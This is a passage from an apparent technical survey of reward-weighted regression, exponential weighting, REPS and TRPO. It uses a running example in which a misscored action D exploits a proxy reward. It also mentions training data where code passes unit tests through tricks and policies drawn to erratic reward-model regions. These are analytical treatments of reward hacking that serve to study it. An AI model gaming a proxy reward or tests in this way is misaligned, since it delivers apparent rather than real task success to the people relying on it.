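The policy then converges to an optimal one. Each round multiplies the ratio between two actions' probabilities by the ratio of their Q values. If one action is worse in the long run, its probability shrinks geometrically, while the exact update never removes the best action. With finitely many states and actions, the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but it can shrink more slowly with continuous actions.

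These conditions exclude most practical uses. Neural networks violate the second one, and the exponential weights of Peters and Schaal and of Peng and colleagues fall outside the theorem because it allows only linear changes to the reward. Štrupl and colleagues showed that increasing transformations of the reward can change the best policy, contrary to Peters and Schaal's argument that suitable ones do not. The optimal policy is again the one for the proxy reward, so in the running example it always chooses D.

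*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) weakens the conditions to allow rewards of zero and starting policies that never take some actions, as long as the starting policy earns some reward from every state. The update then converges to the best policy among those that use only the starting policy's actions. If D started with probability zero, its probability would stay at zero, and the policy would converge to C.

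They also bounded the number of rounds. For one-step problems with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy is within ε of the best after

log((1 − p)/(pε)) / log E

rounds, where p is the starting probability of the best action and E is the ratio of the best reward to the second best. In the running example, p = 0.01 and E = 6/3 = 2, so an error of 0.1 takes at most 10 rounds. The exact calculation gives 7. Halving the allowed error adds only one round to the bound.

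For longer problems with discounted rewards, the bound grows as a power of 1/ε, and the exponent may be very large. With a discount factor of 0.9, if some state's best first action is worth only half the maximum value, Brun and Sun's formula gives an exponent of about 98. They note that this is a worst-case bound and that convergence may be much faster on typical problems. By comparison, value iteration, which repeatedly computes the best action from a known model, needs a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε).

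All of these results assume that each regression runs to completion, but neural network training usually stops after a fixed number of gradient steps. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this case for one-step problems with positive rewards and exact expectations. The algorithm takes S gradient steps towards the reward-weighted target before it collects new data, and S = 1 gives REINFORCE. With a small enough learning rate, the policy converges to the best action for any S, and the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of gradient steps.

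A large S helps when the best action starts out rare. In one of their tests, the version with S = 1 stayed close to the second-best action for a long time, while the one with S = 512 kept improving. REINFORCE follows the steepest local improvement, which can lead to a common action that is good but not the best. The reward-weighted target always gives the highest-scoring action the largest proportional boost, however rare it is. If that action is an error like D, the same boost leads the policy to it sooner.

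### An implicit trust region

Reward-weighted regression has no learning rate and no KL budget, yet each update moves only a limited distance. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* shows which limit it obeys. The paper measures the change with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π′ || π) = Σ π(a) (π′(a)/π(a) − 1)²,

which is the average squared relative change in the action probabilities. For the closed-form update, π′/π equals Q/V, so the divergence is Var(Q)/V². This is also the relative improvement from changing one action. In every state, the policy changes by exactly as much as it improves.

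No policy within the same chi-squared divergence of the old policy gains more than the reward-weighted update. For a single state, the gain from a new policy π′ is the average of (π′/π − 1)(Q − V) under the old policy π. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence times the standard deviation of Q. If the divergence is at most Var(Q)/V², the gain is at most Var(Q)/V, which the update achieves. The paper extends the result to many states, where it holds for a first-order approximation of the improvement and gives more weight to states that successful trajectories visit often.

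The spread of the action-values sets the radius of this trust region, so nobody has to choose it. As a result, the update can be very small. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the policy picks each half the time, one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the way to the best policy's 50.5%.

The chi-squared limit also tightly restricts how much a rare action's probability can grow in one round. In the first round of the running example, the chi-squared divergence is 0.26, and no policy within that distance can choose D more than 6% of the time. The same update has a KL divergence of 0.12 nats from the initial policy, and a KL limit of that size would allow 9%. If D's initial probability had been 0.01%, the chi-squared limit would allow 0.5% and the KL limit 2.6%. D's probability can still rise further in later rounds, because each round's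 distance is measured from the latest policy.

By this identity, the chi-squared divergence between two policies can also show, without any new trials, how much success conditioning has improved performance. But it measures improvement in the reward used for training. In round 2 of the example, it would show a 22% gain just before the true reward starts to fall.

Many applications use a threshold to turn a graded score into success or failure, which replaces the reward with a cruder proxy. The paper proves that this multiplies the gain in true reward by two factors, compared with conditioning on the true reward itself. The first is how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions, measured by the ratio of standard deviation to mean. The second is the correlation between the two rewards' action-values. In the running example, counting any score above 2 as a success gives C a probability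 of 0.95 and D 0.05 after one round, for an expected true reward of 2.85. Counting only scores above 3 leaves only D, and the expected true reward drops to zero.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

If the reward is always 0 or 1, weighting the samples means keeping the successes and discarding the failures. In language-model training this is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model writes many answers, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and the model trains on those that pass. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The update multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the chance of success after that token to the chance before it.

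Reward-weighted regression suits text generation because adding a token changes the text deterministically. In a random environment, some successes come from luck, so a new policy that copies the actions may not reproduce the success.

In *Marathoner* (2026), the language model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs. About a quarter of the attempts with each program passed every unit test and counted as successes (14,159, 13,583 and 13,078). A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, then trained on the successful attempts, so the "old policy" in the formula was Kimi K3's. An attempt that passes the tests through a trick gets the same weight as a correct solution, whereas D has an advantage in the running example because its score is twice C's.

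Discarding a failed attempt can also discard good steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge each step of the failed attempts, then trains on the good steps and ignores the bad ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, ordinary rejection sampling raised the share of problems solved by 2.4%, and the step-by-step version raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

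*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared rejection sampling with GRPO on a synthetic counting task, using a four-billion-parameter model and the same training problems and checker for both methods. When trained on problems the starting model could sometimes solve, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy on new problems, while rejection sampling reached 66.9%, slightly below the starting model's 67.3%. Resampling from the updated model, for three rounds in total, raised rejection sampling to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO.

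Part of the difference may come from how the training examples are selected. Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per problem, so a problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields about 173 training examples, while one that it solves 5% of the time yields about 10. Hard problems made up about a third of one training set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 accepted answers. Štrupl and colleagues note more generally that, with function approximation, reward-weighted regression gives more weight to errors in higher-value states. GRPO also learns from failed answers and draws new samples at every step, and most of its gain came from hard problems. The comparison covers only one kind of task and one small model.

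### Adding a constant to the reward

Rescaling the rewards leaves the update unchanged, but adding a constant c does not. In a one-step problem with rewards r, the new policy becomes

π(r + c)/(V + c) = [V/(V + c)] × (πr/V) + [c/(V + c)] × π.

Adding a constant c to the reward makes the new policy a mixture of the ordinary update and the old policy. With c = 10 in the running example, the ordinary update has a weight of 0.15. The first round raises the expected proxy reward by 0.07 instead of 0.45, and D goes from 1% to 1.4% instead of 3.5%. In long tasks even a small constant has a large effect, because adding c at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to Q, which is 100c when γ = 0.99.

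Policy-gradient methods show the same effect when they learn from data that an older policy produced. They subtract a baseline, usually the average reward, from each reward, so lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding a constant to every reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this introduces a term that imitates an older version of the policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and also finds that the term keeps the policy from moving too far from the data.

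In the running example, the constant slows the policy and also makes its path worse. With c = 10, stopping at the best round gives a true reward of 1.91 (round 8), compared with 2.13 (round 2) without the constant. D's probability is about 10% at both peaks. Without the constant, each round multiplies the odds of C against A by 3 and the odds of D against C by only 2, so the policy shifts from A to C faster than from C to D. With the constant, these factors are 13/11 = 1.18 and 16/13 = 1.23, so the shift from C to D is faster.

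Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. If every reward falls by 1, a single round gives a true reward of 2.38, higher than any round in the table, and leaves D at 7%. However, A's reward becomes zero, so its probability drops to zero and stays there. That is harmless here because A is the worst of the three correctly scored actions, but a noisy estimate could eliminate a good action this way. Subtracting more than 1 would make A's weight negative, and the guarantee of improvement would no longer apply.

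Using raw returns as weights therefore requires choosing a zero point, and often adding a constant to make them positive. Exponential weights avoid this choice because adding a constant to every return multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized.

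## What exponentiating the return does

Exponential weights are positive even when returns are negative, and adding a constant to every return doesn't change the update. Adding a constant to the reward at every time step still matters if trajectories differ in length, because longer ones collect it more often.

The EM derivation also treats the weight as a probability of success, which cannot exceed 1. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that this restriction is mild. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting that limit from all of them makes every exponent zero or negative and leaves an equivalent problem.

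### Temperature and scale

The drawback is that the weights now depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature η by ten. The temperature is therefore in the same units as the return, and a sample whose return is η higher than another's gets e (about 2.72) times its weight.

This table shows one exact round on the running example, from the same starting policy, at different temperatures:

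| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 1.91 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 2.31 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 3.63 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 5.82 | 0.15 |

At a very high temperature the policy hardly changes, and at a very low one it almost always picks the action with the highest score. Multiplying the rewards by ten while leaving the temperature η at 2 would raise D's probability after one round from 0.07 to above 0.9999.

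The rows also apply to repeated updates. Two rounds at η = 2 multiply each probability by exp(R/2) twice, so with exact averages they end at the same policy as one round at η = 1. The temperature sets how far each round moves the policy along a fixed path, and here the true reward peaks at 1.86, near η = 1.9. The relative payoff update reached 2.13 because it uses ratios of rewards, which favour the shift from A to C. Exponential weights use differences, and D leads C by 3 while C leads A by only 2. Exponential weighting is the limit of the relative payoff update with a very large constant added to the rewards and many rounds, so its peak is close to the 1.91 found earlier with a constant of 10.

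*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds a similar peak in a simplified mathematical model of choosing among sampled answers by exponentiated reward. With 50 samples, the error is lowest at an intermediate temperature. A higher temperature uses too little of the reward's information, while a lower one can amplify its mismatch with the true reward. The best temperature rises with this mismatch, which is hard to measure in practice. According to *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a tutorial on planning methods, the temperature needs tuning for each application, and low values may reduce robustness to disturbances.

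### Extra weight for luck

When a method weights whole trajectories by exp(R/η), EM raises the average of exp(R/η). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by η puts this objective in units of return:

η log E[exp(R/η)] ≈ E[R] + Var(R)/(2η).

The approximation comes from expanding the exponential and the logarithm to second order. It is accurate when the temperature η is large compared with the spread of returns, and exact when the returns are normally distributed. The objective adds a bonus for variance, which grows as η falls.

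Suppose a safe action always returns 1, and a gamble returns 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's expected return Q is 0.6, so the safe action is better.

| Temperature | Safe action, exp(1/η) | Gamble, average of exp(R/η) | Gamble, exp(Q/η) | Gamble's value, η log E[exp(R/η)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 4.82 | 1.82 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 0.76 |

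The gamble gets more weight than the safe action at η = 1 and less at η = 5, with the switch at η = 2.24. The last column is what economists call a certainty equivalent, which *Particle Value Functions* (2017) describes as the smallest guaranteed return that an agent would accept instead of an uncertain one. At η = 1, the gamble averages 0.6 but has a certainty equivalent of 1.57.

Starting from an even split, five exact rounds at η = 1 raise the gamble's probability to 0.95 and lower the expected return from 0.80 to 0.62. EM's improvement guarantee still holds, but it applies to the average of exp(R/η) rather than the expected return.

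Levine traces the problem to the inference itself. The E-step infers which trajectories are likely given success, and success is evidence of good luck as well as of good actions. At η = 1, conditioning on success raises the probability that the gamble pays off from 0.2 to 0.2 × e³/4.82 = 0.83. Under this reweighted distribution q, the gamble's average return is 2.50, and subtracting the KL divergence of q from the true odds, 0.93 nats, gives the 1.57 in the table. In a longer task, one very good but unlikely next state can dominate the estimated value of an action in the same way.

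Levine corrects this by requiring q to keep the true transition probabilities, as MPO does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends the same correction and calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference. In a one-step problem, the correction is to average an action's returns before exponentiating, which gives the weight exp(Q/η). The gamble's average return of 0.6 is less than the safe action's 1, so the gamble gets less weight at every temperature.

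This requires an estimate of Q, which MPO learns with a neural network. Advantage-weighted regression exponentiates the return that followed each action, so it is still biased towards lucky outcomes in a random environment, even though it subtracts the state's value first.

### The counterexample

Peters and Schaal needed positive weights for rewards with no lower limit, so they looked for a transformation of the reward that would leave the best policy unchanged. They required it to be strictly monotonic and non-negative, with a finite integral over the positive numbers. In an appendix, Štrupl and colleagues show that such conditions are not sufficient. One action always pays 1. The other pays 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2/3. They transform each reward r into 3ʳ, which is an exponential weight with η = 0.91. The safe action then scores 3, and the risky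 one scores

(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 9 = 11/3,

so the best policy for the transformed reward always takes the worse action. At any temperature above 1.44, the safe action would have stayed ahead.

Strictly, 3ʳ breaks one of Peters and Schaal's conditions, because its integral over the positive numbers is infinite. But their claim also fails for their own transformation, τ exp(−τc), where c is a cost. With c = 2 − r and τ = log 3, this transformation satisfies all three conditions and still gives the risky action 11/9 times the weight of the safe one.

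The two papers' claims conflict less for Peters and Schaal's own application, where the cost of a command was a deterministic function of the situation and the command. An increasing transformation preserves the order of fixed numbers, so the best command in each situation stays the best. The order can change only when the transformation comes before an average. This happens when the environment is random, or when a restricted policy has to compromise between situations or has exploration noise it cannot remove.

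Štrupl and colleagues instead allow linear transformations, which avoid the problem. As they note, though, making the rewards positive this way requires a known lower bound on them.

### Risk-seeking and risk-averse search

Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, connect exponential weights to an older theory of risk. They maximize

−(1/γ) log E[exp(−γR)],

where a positive γ penalizes variance and a negative γ rewards it. As γ approaches zero, the objective becomes the expected return. Setting γ = −1/η gives the objective above. The temperature in relative entropy policy search has to be positive, so γ is always negative, and Nass and colleagues call the method "risk-seeking by construction". The same argument covers any method that weights sampled returns by exp(R/η).

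Some of the variance comes from the policy and some from the environment. If the policy chooses the safe action and the gamble with equal probability, the variance of the return is 0.76. Only 0.04 of this comes from the difference between the two actions' expected returns, which is what a learner should respond to. The other 0.72 comes from the gamble's randomness.

Nass and colleagues found the two sources hard to separate. In their analysis of a one-dimensional problem, a risk-averse update always reduced exploration, which may end the search too early. A risk-seeking update could increase exploration, but could also point away from the best solution. In their simulation of a racket hitting a shuttlecock towards a target, extremely risk-averse policies tended to fall short and extremely risk-seeking ones tended to overshoot.

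In a more detailed simulation of a robot arm, moderate risk aversion gave a higher expected reward than the neutral objective, but the results for variance were too noisy to interpret. Attempts to train strokes with different levels of risk failed, and the paper attributes this to the hardware and the mixing of the two kinds of variance.

*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) provides a cleaner test. Agents balanced a simulated pole on a cart, and whenever the cart was to the right of a certain point, the reward included random noise with mean zero and variance 1, which left the expected reward unchanged. An agent trained with a risk-seeking exponential objective (equivalent to η = 1) favoured the noisy region, and one trained with the opposite sign avoided it. By the formula above, noise of this size is equivalent to about 0.5 of extra reward per step at η = 1. Each setting was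 run five times, and both agents still balanced the pole well. The noise affected the reward but not the cart's motion, so a policy could be drawn in the same way to regions where a reward model's scores are erratic.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) reports that seeking risk, by emphasizing the highest returns, can speed up learning, depending on the learning rates and on chance. *Particle Value Functions* suggests that it may help in deterministic environments, where an agent can repeat a successful trajectory exactly. Neither paper finds that seeking risk reliably improves the expected return.

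### Effective sample size

The calculations so far used exact averages, but a real batch is finite, and a low temperature can leave most of it with almost no weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of samples if all weights are equal, and it approaches 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. Suppose 100 draws from the starting policy contain 50 A, 30 B, 19 C and one D. The effective sample size is then 96 at η = 5, 63 at η = 2, 7.6 at η = 1 and 1.1 at η = 0.5. At the lowest temperature, the single D has 94% of the total weight. *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (2015) describes the same effect in path integral control, where a small temperature leaves an effective sample size "close to one sample".

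Refitting a bell curve to such a batch centers it on the dominant sample with almost no spread, which ends exploration. In *Inferring Smooth Control*, Watson and Peters (2022) warn against fitting a high-dimensional distribution to a few effective samples. They also relate the number of effective samples to a divergence between the old and new distributions. The effective share of a large batch is about 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence that limits reward-weighted regression. In the first round of reward-weighted regression on the running example, the divergence is 0.26, so about 79 of 100 samples remain effective.

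*Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026) proves that if no cost is negative, M samples give an effective sample size of at least M × exp(−2 × average cost/η), with high probability in large batches. Halving the temperature η squares the guaranteed fraction of M. The bound can be very loose. If each action's cost is its shortfall from D's score of 6, the bound at η = 2 is only 1.4 effective samples out of 100, while the actual number is 63.

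A small effective sample size does not show whether the dominant sample reflects a good action or a scoring error. In the running example at η = 1, the 99 draws other than D have an effective sample size of 56, and adding the single draw of D lowers it to 7.6. A rare action whose true score was 6 would lower it just as much.

Watson and Peters compare several ways of setting the temperature η. The simplest is to tune a constant by hand. Other methods divide the returns by their range or standard deviation within the batch, which removes the effect of reward scale. Peters and Schaal's rule sets η to the weighted average cost, but Watson and Peters object that this rule comes from the probabilistic interpretation and doesn't guarantee a better search. Relative entropy policy search computes η from a limit on the KL divergence.

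Watson and Peters propose two rules of their own. One chooses the η that maximizes the estimated return minus a penalty that grows as the effective sample size shrinks. The other chooses the η that gives a target effective sample size. In the running example, a target of 50 gives η ≈ 0.9 for the 99 draws without D. Keeping that η when D is added would give D 45% of the weight. The rule instead raises η to about 1.7, which limits D to about 10% but would limit a real discovery just as much.

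## Relative entropy policy search

Relative entropy policy search (REPS) replaces a hand-set temperature with a limit on KL divergence, also called relative entropy. The designer chooses how far one update may move the policy, and the algorithm computes the temperature that moves it exactly that far. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) introduced the limit in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* because a policy chosen purely for its estimated return tends to rely too heavily on a small set of data.

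### Optimization bias

Suppose ten actions are equally good, and a robot tries each once, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in the scores. On average, the highest score is 1.54 above the true value. A policy that switches to the top-scoring action gains nothing and stops trying the other nine.

This is optimization bias, in which the search for the best estimate favours actions whose estimates are too high. Peters and colleagues describe a version that affects whole states. If a robot has tried only bad actions in some state, the policy with the best estimated return avoids that state, so the robot never discovers the good actions there. They attribute this to small samples, errors in a learned model and sometimes the update itself. For example, an update that always takes the best action seen so far removes most exploration and often settles quickly on a mediocre policy.

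More trials would correct the estimates for the ten equal actions. They wouldn't help with action D in the running example, because every further trial of D returns the same score of 6. Limiting each update slows the move towards both kinds of mistake, but more trials remove only the first kind.

### The constrained problem

Let p(s, a) be the share of the observed samples in which the agent was in state s and took action a. The new distribution q(s, a) is the product of how often the new policy visits s and how often it chooses a there. REPS chooses q to maximize the average reward per time step,

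Σ q(s, a) r(s, a),

subject to three constraints:

- KL(q || p) ≤ ε, the KL budget.
- For every state s′, Σₐ q(s′, a) = Σ q(s, a) P(s′|s, a), where P gives the transition probabilities.
- The probabilities in q add up to 1.

The second constraint requires the state distribution to be stationary, meaning that the probability of being in each state stays the same from one step to the next. Without it, q could put most of its probability on a rewarding state that no policy can reach that often. Large problems have too many states to enforce this for each one, so Peters and colleagues require only that the average values of chosen state features stay the same from one step to the next.

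Only the relative entropy budget makes the problem depend on the data, meaning the states and actions the agent has tried. Without it, the same equations describe ordinary optimal control.

### Weights, values and temperature

The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a multiplier, which acts as a price for violating it. Let η be the multiplier for the budget, V(s) the one for the stationarity of state s, and λ the one for the total probability. Collecting terms gives

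L = Σ q(s, a) [ δ(s, a) − η log( q(s, a)/p(s, a) ) − λ ] + ηε + λ,

where

δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) − V(s).

Setting the derivative with respect to q(s, a) to zero gives δ − η log(q/p) − η − λ = 0. Solving for q and normalizing gives

q(s, a) = p(s, a) exp( δ(s, a)/η ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p exp(δ/η) over all states and actions. This is an exponential tilt of the data, and its temperature is the multiplier of the budget.

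V acts as a value function, although the derivation never defined one. The Bellman error δ is the amount by which the reward plus the next state's value exceeds the current state's value. In REPS the baseline V follows from the stationarity constraint, whereas in advantage-weighted regression Peng and colleagues had to choose a baseline and train a network to predict it.

Substituting q back into L leaves a function of the multipliers alone, called the dual:

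g(η, V) = ηε + η log Σ p(s, a) exp( δ(s, a)/η ).

For any positive η and any V, g is an upper bound on the reward of every distribution that meets the constraints. REPS minimizes g to find the lowest bound, which equals the reward of the best q. Since g is convex, a standard optimizer can find its minimum. The derivative of g with respect to η is ε − KL(q || p), so the KL divergence equals ε at the minimum. The derivative with respect to V is zero when q is stationary.

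The running example has one state, so V cancels and the dual depends only on η. With ε = 0.1, the dual is 2.54 at η = 1, 2.18 at η = 2 and 2.32 at η = 5, with a minimum of 2.17 at η = 2.43. No policy within 0.1 nats of the starting policy can have an expected proxy reward above 2.17, and the tilt at η = 2.43 reaches that value. It gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.341, 0.309, 0.296 and 0.054, with an expected true reward of 1.85. In a batch of 100 draws that contains one D, the effective sample size at this temperature is 77, compared with 7.6 at η = 1.

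Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the computed η by ten and leave the policy unchanged, so the designer doesn't need to know the scale of the rewards. The budget ε still needs tuning. Peters and colleagues note that the right size depends on the problem and the number of samples, and that a very large ε can "destroy the policy".

To turn this into a learning algorithm, they replace the sums over states and actions with averages over samples, so the robot needs no model of its dynamics. Each round has four steps:

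1. Run the current policy and record the state, action, reward and next state at each step.
2. Estimate δ for each state–action pair from its recorded transitions.
3. Minimize the dual to find η and V.
4. Multiply the old policy's action probabilities by exp(δ/η) and renormalize in each state.

Step 4 uses the old policy instead of raw counts, so the new policy is also defined in unsampled states. With continuous states and actions, most state-action pairs occur only once, so their δ is estimated from a single next state. A lucky transition therefore gets extra weight, as in the previous section's gamble.

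### The episodic version

Many robot tasks are short movements with one score at the end. For these, it is simpler to search over the parameters of the movement, as PoWER does. A distribution p(θ), usually a bell curve in several dimensions, proposes parameter settings θ, and each setting gets a return R(θ). There are no states to keep stationary, so V disappears. The new distribution is proportional to p(θ) exp(R(θ)/η), and the dual has a single unknown. One round works as follows:

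1. Draw N parameter settings from the current bell curve and run each one on the robot or in simulation.
2. Find the η that minimizes ηε + η log( (1/N) Σ exp(Rᵢ/η) ).
3. Give each setting the weight exp(Rᵢ/η), divided by the sum of all the weights.
4. Refit the bell curve to the settings by weighted maximum likelihood.

The tilt and the fit are the E-step and M-step from earlier sections. Peters and colleagues thought episodic REPS might be equivalent to the version of PoWER that applied to their problems, so they did not compare the two. They said the general relation between REPS and the reward-weighted methods was "not yet fully understood".

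The budget limits the weights in step 3 but not the bell curve fitted in step 4, so the curve can still become too narrow when the sample is small. To prevent this, Nass and colleagues mention using the mode-seeking fit described earlier or adding a second KL limit to the fitting step, as MPO does.

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) used episodic REPS, with 20 trials per round, to train a simulated arm to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. To reduce the number of unknowns, they learned only the part of each motor command that does not depend on the state and kept the feedback part fixed. They wrote the task as a logical formula and scored each trial by how far it was from violating the formula. This score is defined only for a whole trajectory, so it suits episodic REPS. The policies trained on this score beat those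 trained on hand-written rewards, although Li and colleagues judged both by the same score.

Liang, Saxena and Kroemer (2020), in *Learning Active Task-Oriented Exploration Policies for Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap*, used the same algorithm to plan how a robot arm should drag a box to a target, and to estimate the box's mass and friction from recorded movements. Both searches converged within 10 rounds. A third search, over the exploratory movements, had to average each evaluation over many simulated boxes and goals. REPS was too slow for this, so they switched to estimating gradients from small perturbations.

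### The original experiments

Peters and colleagues first tested REPS against ordinary and natural policy gradients on three small problems with known solutions. In the two hardest, the agent moves along a chain of states. One action moves it forward without reward until it reaches the end of the chain, where it receives 10 per step. The other action returns it to the start and gives an immediate reward of 2. An agent that learns only from nearby rewards may settle for the 2. The double-chain version adds a second chain from the same start, with a reward of 5 at its end.

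REPS performed best on all three problems, averaged over 150 runs. All methods started from the same random policies, and Peters and colleagues tuned the gradient methods for maximum performance. But they deliberately made the double chain harder for methods that take small steps, so that problem is not a neutral test.

Peters and colleagues also tried the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With the same state features, REPS learned significantly faster than SARSA, an older method that estimates action-values and chooses high-valued actions more often. They attribute the advantage partly to the multiplication by the old policy, which eliminates bad actions faster.

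The third experiment was in simulated table tennis. The robot had a large set of strokes, and REPS adjusted the network that chose which stroke to use for each incoming ball. The reward was 1 for a successful hit and 0 for a failure. When the initial choice of strokes succeeded about 24% of the time, learning could stall at a success rate of about 39%. With a better start, the success rate reached up to 59%.

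A KL budget limits how much the policy can change in one round, but it doesn't prevent premature convergence, the problem that motivated it. A stroke that does badly in its first few trials can still lose probability in every round until the robot no longer tries it.

### Guarantees of near-optimality

Early theory assumed that REPS solves its dual exactly in every round. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) treats REPS as a form of mirror descent, an optimization method with known convergence guarantees. In each round, mirror descent maximizes the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the last solution. REPS limits this movement instead of penalizing it, which only changes the learning rate, here 1/η.

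In practice, an optimizer stops close to the minimum. Pacchiano, Lee and colleagues asked in *Near Optimal Policy Optimization via REPS* (2021) whether the resulting policy is also close to the best. It may not be, because the approximate q may violate the stationarity constraint, and the policy extracted from it can then visit states at quite different rates from those q implies.

They proved that the loss is small when the gradient of the dual is small. If the transition probabilities are known, the number of gradient steps needed to come within x of the best policy grows as 1/x², so halving the error takes four times as many steps. With only sampled transitions, the number of samples needed grows as 1/x⁸, so halving the error takes 256 times as many. The sampled case is harder because the average over next states is inside an exponential, which biases simple gradient estimates. The sample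 bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁸, which is 100 million for a discount factor of 0.9.

These are worst-case upper bounds, and REPS may need far fewer samples on an ordinary problem. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, that the data include every action in every state with at least some minimum probability, and that every policy visits every state at some minimum rate. They cover a single solution of the REPS problem with a fixed temperature, not repeated updates. Methods that solve for q and V together can achieve 1/x with known transitions, and Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether REPS can match this.

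### What one budget guarantees

A KL budget limits the probability of every event, whatever the rewards are. Suppose an event has probability u under the old distribution and v under the new one. Merging all outcomes into "event" and "no event" can only lower a KL divergence, so

v log(v/u) + (1 − v) log( (1 − v)/(1 − u) ) ≤ KL(q || p) ≤ ε.

For u = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the left-hand side reaches 0.1 at v = 0.081. An action that the old policy chose 1% of the time can therefore have at most about an 8% probability after one update, however large its score. The next table gives this maximum for other cases.

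| Probability before | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 13% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 8.1% | 22% |
| 10% | 14% | 26% | 50% |

REPS approaches the maximum only when one action's score is far higher than all the others. In the running example, D gets 5.4% because part of the budget goes to shifting probability from A to C. If D's score rose from 6 towards infinity, η would rise with it, D's probability would approach 8.1%, and the other three actions would keep their original proportions. The update would then lower the expected true reward from 1.67 to 1.55. With the temperature fixed at 2.43, a score of 60 would give D almost all the probability.

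The limit applies to good actions too. A budget of 0.1 keeps C, which starts at 19%, below about 38%.

The next table shows one exact REPS update on the running example with different budgets.

| Budget | Temperature | D | Maximum for D | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 1.9% | 2.7% | 1.86 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 5.4% | 8.1% | 2.17 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 17% | 22% | 2.84 | 1.80 |
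| 1 | 1.1 | 31% | 36% | 3.43 | 1.59 |

The peak true reward of 1.86, found earlier at a temperature near 1.9, corresponds to a budget near 0.19. The maximum for D applies only to one update, so later updates can raise D further.

The meaning of "event" depends on which distribution the budget limits. In the original REPS, it is the share of time steps that the agent spends in each state taking each action. In the episodic version, it is the distribution over the parameters of a whole movement. The limit then also covers anything that can happen during a trial, such as dropping the cup, because the update doesn't change the physics that turns parameters into outcomes. The weighted samples stay within the limit, but the Gaussian fitted to them may exceed it.

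### Natural gradients and TRPO

The natural policy gradient starts from almost the same problem as REPS, but it uses a linear approximation of the objective and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, so it is accurate only for small steps. Peters and colleagues add that it needs data from the current policy, whereas REPS can also learn from another policy's samples.

In the running example, if the policy applies a softmax to one adjustable score per action, a natural gradient step is an exponential tilt whose temperature is the reciprocal of the learning rate. With the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence, a budget of 0.1 gives a temperature of 1.97 instead of 2.43. The actual KL divergence is then 0.17, and D's probability rises to 7.7%. The approximation underestimates the divergence because D's reward is far from the average.

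Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) corrects for this by checking the step. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, designed it for neural networks with tens of thousands of parameters. They proved that a new policy's expected return is at least an estimate made from the old policy's data, minus a constant C times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. Maximizing this lower bound can never make the policy worse. But C is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage, or 39,600 times it at γ = 0.99, so maximizing the bound allows only tiny steps. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit of 0.01 on the average KL divergence and uses a line search to find a step that meets it.

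Averaged over five runs, TRPO solved all the simulated swimming, hopping and walking tasks. The natural gradient with a fixed penalty did not learn to hop or walk forward, even with the best step size from the range Schulman and colleagues tried. This supports fixing the size of the policy change, as REPS does, rather than the temperature. Schulman and colleagues preferred their own method to REPS partly because REPS has to solve a nonlinear optimization in every round, which takes a lot of computation.

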